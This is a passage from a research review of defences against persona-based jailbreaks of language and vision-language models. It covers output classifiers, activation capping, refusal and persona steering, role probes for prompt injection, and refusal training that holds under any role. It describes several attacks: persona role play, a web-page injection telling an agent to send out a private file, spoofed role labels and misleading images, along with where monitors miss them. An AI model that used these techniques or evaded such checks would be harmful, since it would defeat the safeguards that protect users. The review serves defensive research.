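In the human audit by Tan and colleagues, a classifier from HarmBench missed 16.5% of the harmful answers to harmful requests. If it were used to filter LLaVA's answers to the pictured personas and missed the same share of harmful ones, the personas' success rate would fall from 38% to about 6%. But the classifier in the audit was given the original harmful request. A deployed classifier might receive only the answer, or the answer with an innocent-looking prompt.

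The persona can also change m, because it affects how the answer is written. A swindler in a crime novel may explain a confidence trick, and whether the passage is harmful depends on how much usable detail it contains. A classifier may flag a mere description of the character, as Llama Guard sometimes did, or miss real instructions among dialogue and jokes. One comic answer that the judges missed was a cheerful social media post encouraging people to join a dangerous internet challenge. The main sign of harm was the challenge's name in a hashtag.

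The choice of classifier affects which of these errors is more common. In a set of answers to harmless requests, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 43.7% of the harmless answers. BeaverDam-7B wrongly flagged 8.9%, but missed 51.1% of the few answers that people considered harmful. As a filter, the HarmBench classifier would block a lot of harmless fiction, while BeaverDam-7B would let through much of the harmful content. Azulay and colleagues' test does not show where their guard falls between these extremes, because it compared harmful answers with refusals and included no harmless stories.

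### Comparing results, costs and adaptive attacks

The table gives one or two results for each defence. The percentages come from different attacks and judges, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Tests against attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | Pictured persona on LLaVA: 38% → 30% | Not measured | None |
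| AdaShield (fixed) | MM-SafetyBench average: 22.2% → 3.5% | With comics, up by more than 80 points on five models | None in these studies |
| AsD | Large reductions for comics on several open models, smaller ones on Gemini | Large rises on most models | None in these studies |
| Self-reflection | Comics on Gemma: 89% → 13.5%; on Qwen: 90% → 68% | Gemma: 0% → 54%; Qwen: 6% → 6% | None |
| ECSO | Pictured persona on LLaVA: 38% → 30.5% | Up to 7 points more than with an image alone, in newer models | Two attacks on one model |
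| Text extraction with WildGuard | Best of eleven disguises: 89% → 43% | 25.8% → 83.3% | Three attacks |
| Output classifier | Caught most harmful answers to one visual jailbreak | Not measured | None |

The last column is the weakest part of the evidence. Chen, Tsai and colleagues note that adaptive prompt injections in text succeeded in an earlier study against every combination of model and defence tested. Prompt injection is a different problem from a persona jailbreak, but the result is a good reason not to rely on tests with fixed attacks.

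The adaptive test of ECSO covered 50 requests to GPT-4o mini. Using an image designed to mislead the captioning step raised the success rate of the code attack from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without a defence. Many of the successes were only outlines of code, so the true rate was probably lower. In the text-extraction study, attacks that evaded the filter by splitting the request between text and image were also weak without it. None of these adaptive attacks used a persona.

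To evade an output classifier, an attacker would have to get the harmful answer in a form that the classifier does not recognise but a person can still use. A character could make that easier, for instance by speaking in slang or code. Screening both the request and the answer should make evasion harder if the two checks fail on different inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they combined their filter with a defence that paraphrases each request several times and takes a vote. The best of the eleven disguises succeeded on 30% of requests against the combination, compared with 43% against the filter alone, and the refusal rate for harmless requests was about the same. They tested the combination on only one guard and one model, and it did not include an output classifier.

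## Reading and constraining the model's role while it runs

Filters and classifiers work on a model's input and output text. Whoever runs the model can also read and change its activations while it answers. Researchers have used this access to estimate which persona a model has adopted and, separately, which message role it assigns to each piece of text.

The two estimates help against different attacks. When a user asks a model to speak as a pictured swindler, the persona changes, but a correct reading of the message roles does not reveal the attack. Measuring the persona may miss an attack in which a note on a photographed noticeboard hijacks the model, because the model may obey the note in its usual helpful manner.

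### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average played character to the default assistant, to build a defence called activation capping. Despite its name, it sets a floor. It keeps activations from falling too far from the assistant end of the axis:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer for one token, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto the axis, and τ is the floor.

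Suppose the floor τ is 5. If the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −3, so the formula subtracts −3v, which adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is +2, so the minimum is 0 and the activation does not change. In both cases, the part of the activation at right angles to the axis stays the same. That part should contain most of what the answer is about, since all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats.

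A simpler method is to push every activation towards the assistant end by the same amount. Lu and colleagues found that this also reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, mostly by leading the models to answer harmlessly rather than refuse. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, says in its account of the study that constant steering risks hurting a model's capabilities. Capping is meant to act only when the model has moved outside its normal range.

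To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 answers, some given as the default assistant and others in character. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving capabilities. They note that this floor is close to the average projection of the assistant's own answers. That is hard to reconcile with the assistant's position near one end of the axis, unless the percentiles are counted down from that end. Either way, with a floor near the assistant's average, many ordinary answers could fall slightly below it and get a small push, while a strongly played character gets a large one.

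Capping one layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped several neighbouring layers at once. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. With these settings, harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50%.

Both figures are relative to the high rates of harmful answers without capping, so even a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts.

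The capability tests covered instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). The researchers included emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. The chosen settings did not lower performance overall, and some settings slightly improved it.

Lu and colleagues also replayed whole conversations with the cap on. In the one where Qwen played a broker of inside information, the capped model was still willing to take the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In others, a simulated user became delusional or suicidal, and the uncapped model drifted into encouraging them, while the capped model did not. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that capping could help where input filters can't, because the user in such a conversation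 may never make a harmful request.

### Personas that a cap could miss

The axis measures how far a character is from the assistant, regardless of the character's morals, so a cap pushes an angel and a demon back by about the same amount. The cap may not push back a harmful persona that stays close to the assistant.

One example may be the compliant persona that Zhong and Li added to two small models, since its direction was nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis. But they added it artificially and did not show that a prompt can create the same state.

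They also tried removing the compliant persona after adding it. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing both at layer 20 brought the refusal rate back from 1.6% to 96.8%, almost its normal level. This recovery is unsurprising, because the second step largely undid the first. Removing the persona two layers later is a better test. That restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at the same layer left them at 1.6%. Removing the persona at layer 24 restored them only to 49.8%. A correction evidently has to come soon after the persona takes effect, which may be one reason why capping needs several layers.

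Another weakness is that the floor depends on the data used to set it. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen 3 32B's default state in 31 languages with a floor calibrated in English, and only the English default was above it. In the other 30 languages, a cap would change the model's default persona, most of all in the languages with the least text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not run a capped model, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

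The direction transferred between languages better than the floor did. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from the assistant end, an axis built in the language of the conversation produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English axis. With strong pushes towards the assistant end, the two axes reduced harm by similar amounts. If the same holds for images, an axis built from text might work on them but need a different floor.

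### Steering refusal and persona separately

Capping relies on refusals returning when the model moves back towards its assistant persona. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* instead changes refusal and persona as two directions. The refusal direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the persona direction is what a role-play prompt adds to the activations for a harmful request. A detector checks each prompt once, and if it classifies the prompt as harmful, the system strengthens refusal and suppresses the persona throughout the answer.

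The study's main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. State-space models carry information forward in a running internal state, whereas transformers use attention to look back at earlier tokens. The table shows the success rates of a role-play attack on this model and a stronger persona attack on Mistral-7B, a transformer.

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba-7B, role play | Mistral-7B, stronger persona attack |
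|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal only | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona only | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

On Falcon-Mamba, strengthening refusal lowered the success rate by 43.5 points and suppressing the persona lowered it by 2. Doing both lowered it by 64 points, 18.5 more than the sum of the separate effects. The combination may work better because each change makes up for a weakness in the other. In a related test that strengthened only refusal, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but some then returned to the character and helped anyway. Suppressing only the persona removed the character but did not strengthen refusal.

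The results on transformers are mixed. The 5.0% for Mistral comes from a single run, and the same combination lowered the success rate of the ordinary role-play attack only from 86.0% to 51.0%. In another test on Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role play from 63.5% to 78.0%. Llama 3.1 8B could not serve as a second test of the stronger attack because, without any defence, the attack succeeded on only 1.0% of requests.

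Much depends on where in the model the researchers measure the two directions. Each layer of a transformer computes an output and adds it to a running total, called the residual stream. For the stronger attack on Mistral, the refusal and persona directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76 in the residual stream but −0.02 in the output of the attention step. If c is this cosine, then removing everything along the persona direction leaves a fraction of any push towards refusal equal to

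1 − c²

That is about 42% in the residual stream and almost 100% in the attention output. The experiment matched the geometry, since the attack still succeeded 100% of the time when the researchers applied the combined intervention in the residual stream.

The combination worked well on one state-space model and unevenly on one transformer. It failed on the other two designs in the study, RWKV-6, which is recurrent, and Zamba2, which mixes attention with a state-space design. All the models were text-only.

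Strengthening refusal through steering whenever the detector found harm also offered little practical advantage over the much simpler defence of returning a fixed refusal message. On a difficult set of harmless requests, the unmodified model refused 32.5%, the steered model 46.3% and the system with the fixed message 47.5%. The comparison did not include persona suppression.

### Measuring who the model thinks is speaking

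Ye and colleagues developed role probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They estimate which message role the model attributes to a token, whatever persona the model is playing.

In ordinary conversations, labels and writing style go together. Text with the user label tends to consist of questions and requests, while text with the tool label tends to look like web pages or data. A probe trained on such conversations might learn only to recognise the styles. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking passages of ordinary web text and placing each one under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical under every label, so the probe could learn only what the labels did to the activations. For the user role, its score is

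Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

where h_t is the activation at token t. The score is the probability, according to the probe, that the model treats the token as the user's. Toolness is the corresponding probability for tool output.

The researchers then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open models, relabelling user-written text as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. If the models relied on the labels, Userness should have fallen to about zero.

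The probes were trained only on labels, but they responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "labelled as user" and "written like a user" in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. This would explain how a model can give an instruction in a web page more authority than its label warrants.

To test whether such confusion matters, the researchers placed a fixed command to send a private file to an outside server in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They surrounded the command with 212 different framings, which changed how strongly the model took it for the user's words, and measured Userness only on the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the injection succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The probe can measure Userness before the model writes anything.

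The command was the same in every framing, so differences in what the agent was asked to do can't explain the results. The framings could still have differed in ways other than the role they suggested, such as how prominent they made the command. That explanation is less likely, though not ruled out, because higher Userness also predicted success among framings that declared the same role.

Style may not dominate in every model. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that models use both the content of a message and structural cues such as formatting, in proportions that differ between models. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist injections that imitate the content of user messages, it was still vulnerable to injections that imitate their structure. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), probes could still distinguish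 instructions from data when the usual link between role and quotation marks was reversed, scoring about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some information about a text's role therefore remains even when the formatting is misleading.

### From a measurement to an alarm

A service knows where each piece of text came from, because it assembled the conversation. It can compare the true source with the probe's estimate and raise an alarm if they differ, for example when the model treats part of a web page as the user's words. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that does this. They trained its probes on conversations made of random tokens, so the probes could not rely on style or meaning. They report that the detector separated clean conversations from those with imitation messages almost perfectly.

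Another test of role probes gave weaker results. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes to measure how much untrusted text resembled a system message. They compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. The table shows the results for the role probes and for a method that tracks how far the model's attention shifts from the user's task.

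| Model | Injections | Role probes | Attention shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Successful | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Failed | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Successful | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Failed | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The role probes did better on injections that succeeded, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that confusion predicts success. But an AUROC of 0.8 means a harmless input outscores a successful injection about one time in five. A service whose inputs are nearly all harmless would either get many false alarms or need a threshold so high that it missed many attacks. Gupta and Tembey changed what the probes measured, so their results are not a replication and do not show how well the original probes would do.

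### Would a pictured character move the same directions?

No one appears to have published a test of activation capping, two-direction steering or role probes with a persona supplied by an image. The main studies of all three used text-only models, so their results may not hold for the swindler in the picture.

Some related findings suggest that they might. D'Incà and colleagues showed that a refusal direction calculated from text can increase refusals of harmful images. *Personality Vector* (2025) took the weight changes that gave a model a personality, learned from written dialogue, and merged them into a vision-language model. The model then preferred images that matched its new personality, and its interpretation of the same image varied with the personality. This shows that a persona learned from text can affect how a model responds to pictures, whereas in the case of the pictured swindler,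 the picture would have to change the persona.

However, Azulay and colleagues describe it as an open question whether images and text share one refusal direction. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the refusal signal collapses in a model's middle layers when image and text conflict. It also cites cases in which a probe could detect a property in the activations, but changing the corresponding direction did not affect the model's behaviour. A monitor might therefore detect a pictured persona that a cap cannot control.

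An experiment on an open multimodal model could settle much of this. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) already estimated and steered refusal directions in one such model, Qwen3-VL, so researchers have the access they need. They would build the Assistant Axis inside the model from text roles alone. This need not take much compute, since Yoo and colleagues came close to the original axis with far fewer roles and questions.

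The model would then answer harmless questions in three conditions: without a character, as a character described in typed text, and as the same character shown in a portrait. The first two would include a neutral picture, so that every condition had an image. The instruction to speak as the character would be typed in both role-play conditions. Harmless questions matter here because a harmful request could move the activations by itself. The two shifts to compare are

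text shift = ⟨h(typed character) − h(no character), v⟩

image shift = ⟨h(pictured character) − h(no character), v⟩

where each h is an average activation over many answers. As an invented example, suppose the projection onto the axis is 10 without a character, 4 with the typed swindler and 7 with the pictured one. The text shift is −6 and the image shift is −3, so the picture moves the model half as far from the assistant. A floor of 8 would correct both. A floor of 6 would correct the typed swindler and leave the pictured one alone.

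A portrait might also shift the activations because it contains a face. The experiment therefore needs a fourth condition in which the model receives the portrait but answers as itself. If the same shift appears, the measurement mostly reflects the image rather than the role the model is playing. Testing harmless characters would also help, because a cap that restricts a pictured nurse as much as a pictured swindler would interfere with harmless role-play.

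The axis captures only part of the change in activations, so the researchers should also compare the full activation differences for typed and pictured characters. If these point in different directions but the characters lead to equally harmful answers, a persona direction learned from text would probably miss the pictured version. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) draws a line from the average activations for refused inputs to those for successful jailbreaks, then measures how far adding an image moves the activations along that line. The same calculation would work for a persona direction.

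The last step would be to test whether this movement causes the harm. The researchers would ask harmful questions while applying the cap and the two-direction intervention, both calibrated only on text. As a control, they should change a random direction by the same amount. If the cap reduced harmful answers by 60% for typed characters but by 20% for pictured ones, they could recalibrate the floor with images and see whether the gap closed. A remaining gap would suggest that the picture works partly through some other direction.

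Role probes would need a separate test for images. The researchers could place the same image under the user and tool labels and train a probe on the activations of the image tokens. An alarm that detects mismatches between the label and the probe's output could still miss errors, because an image that a user uploads is normally part of the user's message. If the model mistook a sign in a photograph for the user's own instruction, the label and the output would both be "user". OpenAI's rules give the words in that photograph no authority, so the probe would need a separate category for attached material.

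### The cost to harmless role play

Many people have good reasons to want a model to leave its assistant persona. A novelist may need a convincing villain, and a language student may want to practise with an ill-tempered shopkeeper. Anthropic reports that pushing models towards the assistant end made them more resistant to role-play prompts in general. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice moved models away from that end, so a cap could also make a model's prose blander.

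None of the four capability tests for activation capping involved fiction or role play. Qwen still played the broker under a cap, which is encouraging, but this was only one conversation, and an information broker resembles a consultant much more than a ghost or a hermit does. In a better test, capped and uncapped models would play a range of harmless characters, and people would judge how faithful and how well written the answers were.

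One way to avoid refusing harmless requests is to intervene only when a detector flags a request as harmful. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, strengthening refusal on every prompt made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86.0% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Strengthening it only on flagged prompts reduced this to 12.0%, the same as without a defence. These requests came from the kind of data used to train the detector, so the result probably overstates how well the method works.

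Role play can also cause detection errors. On RWKV-6, a well-known role-play prompt cut the detection of harmful requests from 100% to zero. On several other models, detectors trained without harmless role-play examples wrongly flagged every harmless request inside a jailbreak template. Adding such examples to the training data fixed this in all but one case. A cap controlled by a poor detector could therefore miss harmful requests and interrupt harmless fiction.

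### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic presents activation capping as research and offers a public demonstration where people can compare a capped model with an ordinary one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer could track a model's position on the Assistant Axis during use to measure drift, but they describe putting such interventions into production as an open challenge. They did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length.

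Monitors for injected instructions seem further along. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic has described using linear probes to flag such instructions for Claude Opus 5. These probes detect commands from third parties, so their use is not evidence that Anthropic also tracks the persona Claude has adopted. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* also cites a 2026 paper on production-ready probes for Google's Gemini models as an example of classifiers that read a model's internal state. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of these commercial models, so only the developers can test whether their monitors miss a pictured character.

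## Training refusal to hold in any role

Caps and probes have to run alongside the model whenever it answers. A developer could instead train the model to decide whether to refuse based on what the user is asking for, regardless of the character it is playing or the layout of the input. If this worked perfectly, the model would decline the same request for help with a fraud whether it was playing the default assistant, a swindler described in text or a swindler shown in a picture, though perhaps in a different voice for each.

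Li, Wen and colleagues (*Disentangling Intent from Role*, 2026) trained text-only models to refuse harmful requests under any persona. Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (*Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, 2025) trained multimodal models to refuse them regardless of the message-role labels and the position of the image. Neither study tested a character shown in an image.

### Defining a refusal that ignores the persona

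Li and colleagues start from a hypothesis about how an ideally trained model would behave:

P(safe answer | p, q) ≈ P(safe answer | q)

Here q is any harmful request and p is any persona. The table shows invented probabilities of refusal for four models.

| Model | Harmful request, no persona | Harmful request, nurse | Harmful request, swindler | Harmless request, swindler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
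| A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A persona jailbreak works on Model A. Models B, C and D respond to harmful requests the same way with or without the persona, but only Model B performs well. Model C helps with most harmful requests, and Model D is useless for fiction. Consistency across personas is therefore only useful in a model that already refuses harmful requests made without a persona, and it does not show how the model handles harmless requests.

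To measure how much the persona matters, Li and colleagues use the conditional mutual information between the answer Y and the persona P, given the request:

I(Y; P | q) = average over p of D( π(y | p, q) ‖ π̄(y | q) )

The term π(y | p, q) is the probability that the model gives answer y as persona p, and π̄ is the average of these probabilities over all personas. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The mutual information is zero if the answer does not depend on the persona. Suppose we consider only whether the model refuses, and the nurse and the swindler are equally likely. Model A then refuses half the time on average, and its mutual information is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no decision. The other models have zero mutual information.

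Nobody can average over every possible persona, so the researchers use an upper bound. If any distribution ρ that does not depend on the persona replaces the average π̄, the result can only stay the same or grow:

I(Y; P | q) ≤ average over p of D( π(y | p, q) ‖ ρ(y | q) )

The model's own answers without a persona serve as ρ, because most models refuse plainly worded harmful requests. For Model A, the resulting upper bound on the mutual information is 1.27 bits. Training that reduces this bound to zero must also reduce the mutual information to zero.

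The consistency loss that Li and colleagues actually minimise is slightly different:

L_consistency = average over p and q of D( π(y | q) ‖ π(y | p, q) )

The answer without a persona acts as a fixed teacher, so training moves only the character's answers, towards the assistant's. The loss also swaps the order of the two distributions, which penalises the model for neglecting any of the answers the assistant might give. In the original order, the model could do well by always giving one stock refusal. Because of the swap, the loss is no longer the derived bound, although both are zero when the distributions match.

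A bigger gap between the hypothesis and the mathematics is that the hypothesis concerns only whether an answer is safe, while Y is the whole answer, including its style. If a model playing a pirate refuses in pirate slang, the answer is safe, but the slang still adds to the mutual information. Fully minimising the consistency loss would therefore make every character drop its voice when it refuses. The trained models do not seem to have gone that far. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B, playing a gruff trickster, refused a dangerous request but kept some of the character's worldly tone and suggested building a model rocket.

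### The rest of the training

Consistency alone would be satisfied by Model C, so Li and colleagues add two other terms:

L = L_preference + 0.1 L_utility + L_consistency

The preference term uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For a safe answer s and a harmful answer h to the same request, it is

L_preference = −log σ( β [ log(π(s)/π₀(s)) − log(π(h)/π₀(h)) ] )

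where π₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely, relative to the original model, and the harmful one less likely. The utility term rewards good answers to harmless requests, to keep the model from turning into Model D.

The training set had 35,000 examples. The researchers first searched automatically for personas that made the model answer harmfully, and kept 100 varied ones that each succeeded at least 60% of the time. They used these in 10,000 preference pairs and added 10,000 ordinary pairs. The remaining 15,000 examples were harmless. About 60% of them were everyday tasks, and the rest were requests that sound harmful but are not. For a third of the harmless examples, another model rewrote the answer in a random persona, so that the trained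 model would not learn to treat a persona as a sign of harm.

### What the consistency term adds

The main test used new personas, based on personality types, that a search had optimised against a different model. The table gives the average attack success rate over seven sets of harmful requests and the average refusal rate over five sets of harmless requests, both in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless requests refused |
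|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.1 | 5.4 | 30.2 | 12.8 |
| Preference training only | 44.7 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 16.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 19.7 | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| Everything except consistency | 9.9 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.5 |
| Full method | 5.4 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 17.9 |

The full method works well against these personas. It also beat having the model check its own answer, which left attack success at 21.7% on Qwen and 8.0% on Llama. But training without the consistency term achieved about 92% of the reduction in both models. Li and colleagues write that models trained without the term remain highly vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile with average attack success below 10%. Adding it lowered attack success by a further 4.5 points on Qwen and 2 on Llama, and slightly reduced needless refusals. These results strongly support including personas in refusal training, but offer weaker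 support for the consistency term, especially on Llama. Training each version several times would show whether the smaller gains are reliable.

Attacks that combined a persona with an existing jailbreak prompt still succeeded 17.6% of the time on Qwen and 13.3% on Llama. An attacker could probably succeed more often, because the test personas were not optimised against the trained models. The training also reduced average attack success on four sets of requests without a persona, from 24.4% to 11.5% on Qwen and from 10.2% to 3.6% on Llama.

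The training had moderate side effects. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 3.7 points on Qwen and 5.1 on Llama. Average scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following barely changed for Llama. Qwen's fell from 65.0% to 62.9%, mostly because its score on school science questions dropped from 66.9% to 59.3%. The simpler kinds of training caused almost the same drop in science, so the consistency term does not explain it, but the researchers understate the effect when they call it negligible.

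### When the labels or the image are out of place

A persona is part of a prompt's content. Shayegani and colleagues kept the wording of each harmful request and changed only the structure around it. They altered the message-role labels, so that the model wrote its answer under the user's label, and they moved the image from its usual place in the input. Combining four image conditions (no image or one of three positions) with normal or altered labels gave eight structures.

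The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard, before and after the defensive training described below. It includes one of the two unusual image positions.

| Structure | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image, normal labels | 0.8 → 0.0 | 26.7 → 4.2 | 5.8 → 6.9 |
| No image, altered labels | 7.5 → 0.0 | 66.4 → 1.9 | 61.4 → 5.4 |
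| Image in its usual place, normal labels | 6.2 → 0.0 | 59.0 → 5.2 | 1.4 → 3.5 |
| Image moved, normal labels | 31.7 → 0.0 | 66.7 → 5.4 | 51.0 → 1.9 |
| Image moved, altered labels | 32.0 → 0.0 | 71.7 → 6.5 | 58.3 → 3.7 |

Before the training, the same request could rarely succeed in one prompt structure and succeed half the time in another. Phi refused reliably when the image was in its usual place but not when it was moved. The image's content made little difference, since a picture of firearms and a picture of flowers gave nearly identical results.

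The label result fits the idea that refusal is tied to one role. OpenAI says its models are designed to play only the assistant in a conversation, and safety training generally teaches refusal in that role. A model has had much less practice declining anything when it writes the user's side. The effect is not universal, though. On a second set of 200 requests, changing only the labels lowered Qwen's rate from 17% to 4%.

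Some of the high attack success rates also depend on how success is judged. For LLaVA with altered labels and the image in the other unusual position, the rate was 93.5% when measured by searching for standard refusal phrases, but 46.7% when measured with Llama Guard. Evidently, many of the answers that were not refusals were harmless.

Shayegani and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations. They calculated the refusal direction r, the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and the average shift a that a changed structure produced. The strength of the shift away from refusal is

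c = −⟨a, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A value of 1 means that the change in structure moved a harmful request along this direction by the full distance between the average harmful and average harmless requests. In Qwen, changing the labels and the image position together brought c close to 1 in the middle layers, while each change alone produced a smaller shift. The cosine similarity between a and −r did not show this difference because it ignores the size of a shift. However, the researchers calculated a only from requests where the attack succeeded. A comparison with failed attempts would be better evidence that the shift defeats the refusal.

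Structural changes also strengthen other jailbreaks. In slides for the same study, Shayegani and Shahariar (2026) report that the average success rate of a group of known jailbreaks against Qwen rose from 35.7% to 84.1% when they added these changes.

Few people can carry out this attack on a commercial service, because the application assigns the role labels. Someone who uploads a picture of a swindler to a chatbot controls the picture and any text in it, but not which message role it belongs to. The experiment matters more as a sign of how narrowly the models had learned to refuse.

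### Training on varied structures

As a remedy, the researchers trained the models to refuse every harmful request and answer every harmless one normally. They used 4,994 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, holding back a fifth for validation, and applied all eight structures to both kinds so that the models could not use the structure to tell them apart. For the same reason, they paired requests with harmful and harmless images at random. They trained only the language model, leaving the vision encoder and projector unchanged.

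After training, attack success fell from 21.3% to 0% on Qwen, from 75.0% to 2.6% on LLaVA and from 47.4% to 2.3% on Phi. These figures are averaged over both ways of judging and every structure except the one with no image and normal labels. Because the test used the same eight structures as the training, it shows that a model can learn to ignore particular variations, but not whether it has learned to ignore structure in general. Holding back one or two structures from training would have tested that. Phi also became slightly less safe in its normal format with an image, where Llama Guard flagged about 18 answers instead of 7.

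The effect on usefulness varied by model. In the plain format without an image, refusals of everyday harmless requests fell from 3.5% to 2.1% on Qwen but rose from 1.9% to 5.0% on LLaVA and from 1.9% to 6.0% on Phi. Accuracy on VQA-V2, a test of questions about images, stayed level for Qwen (81.5% to 81.7%), rose for Phi (62.9% to 71.9%) and fell for LLaVA (67.9% to 63.1%). Most developers would notice LLaVA's loss of nearly five points, though Shayegani and colleagues call it minimal. The test included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it could easily have missed some over-refusal.

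A developer could combine the two methods to protect against pictured characters. The teacher would be the model's answer to a plainly typed request, and the student would be the same model given that request with a typed character, with a pictured character, or inside a picture. Safety training on text alone has reduced harmful answers to images in older models, so Li and colleagues' method might already help a little without any pictures. But an image's position alone had a large effect in Phi, which is a reason to include pictures in the training.

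### The rules that developers publish

Developers also write down how far a persona may change a model's behaviour. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, no persona may override root rules. OpenAI also commits to a stricter limit in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, where customisation and personalisation should never override any principle above the guideline level. This is a written form of invariance, in which a persona may change the style of an answer but not the limits on harm.

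A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented a revised version organised around a few underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. If so, images should still have no authority by default. But a user who types an instruction to answer the question in a picture has delegated authority to the picture, so refusal then has to rest on the limits on harm.

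According to Mowshowitz, the new version also lists manipulation by third parties as a separate kind of risk, which would cover a hostile note in a photograph. Another new rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if someone describes the task as a simulation. This matters for role play by agents, because a model playing a swindler with access to an email account, unlike one limited to chat, could send the swindler's letters to real people.

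Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) expresses the hope that Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct most rules for itself, though there are still some things it should never do. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes one firm rule on honesty, that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. A user who has set up a story may ask a character whether he is human and want the character's answer, so Claude has to work out whether the question is sincere or part of the story.

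In a published system prompt, Anthropic describes Claude as happy to write about fictional characters but tells it to avoid creative content about real, named public figures. An invented swindler is therefore acceptable as a character, but a portrait of a living politician is a problem even without a harmful request. Anthropic also says it may give Claude more specific guidelines on jailbreaking strategies.

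All these rules describe how the models are meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully follow the document, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests of how well the models follow it.

### Playing a villain without helping one

Li and colleagues used CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark for role play, to check whether training a model to make the same decisions in every role makes it worse at playing characters. Qwen's average score for staying consistent with the character fell from 2.83 to 2.82 after the training, and Llama's fell from 2.69 to 2.63. In both models, scores for conversation and for how engaging the role play was dropped by less than 2%.

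This is good evidence that the training does not damage role play in general. It is weaker evidence about villains, since the researchers present the benchmark as a test of harmless role play. *Too Good to be Bad* found that models already portray deceitful and selfish characters less faithfully than kind ones. More refusal training could make this worse. Li and colleagues also measured over-refusal and role play separately, so it is unclear how often the trained models refuse sensitive but harmless requests made to a character, which a thriller writer would make often.

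In principle, playing a role and refusing harmful requests need not conflict much. Suppose a novelist wants a scene in which a swindler talks a widow out of her savings. The scene needs his charm, his lies, her doubts and perhaps his contempt for her afterwards, but not a tested script that a reader could use on a real widow or a reliable way to move the money without being caught. A model can play the swindler convincingly while staying vague about anything someone could use outside the story.

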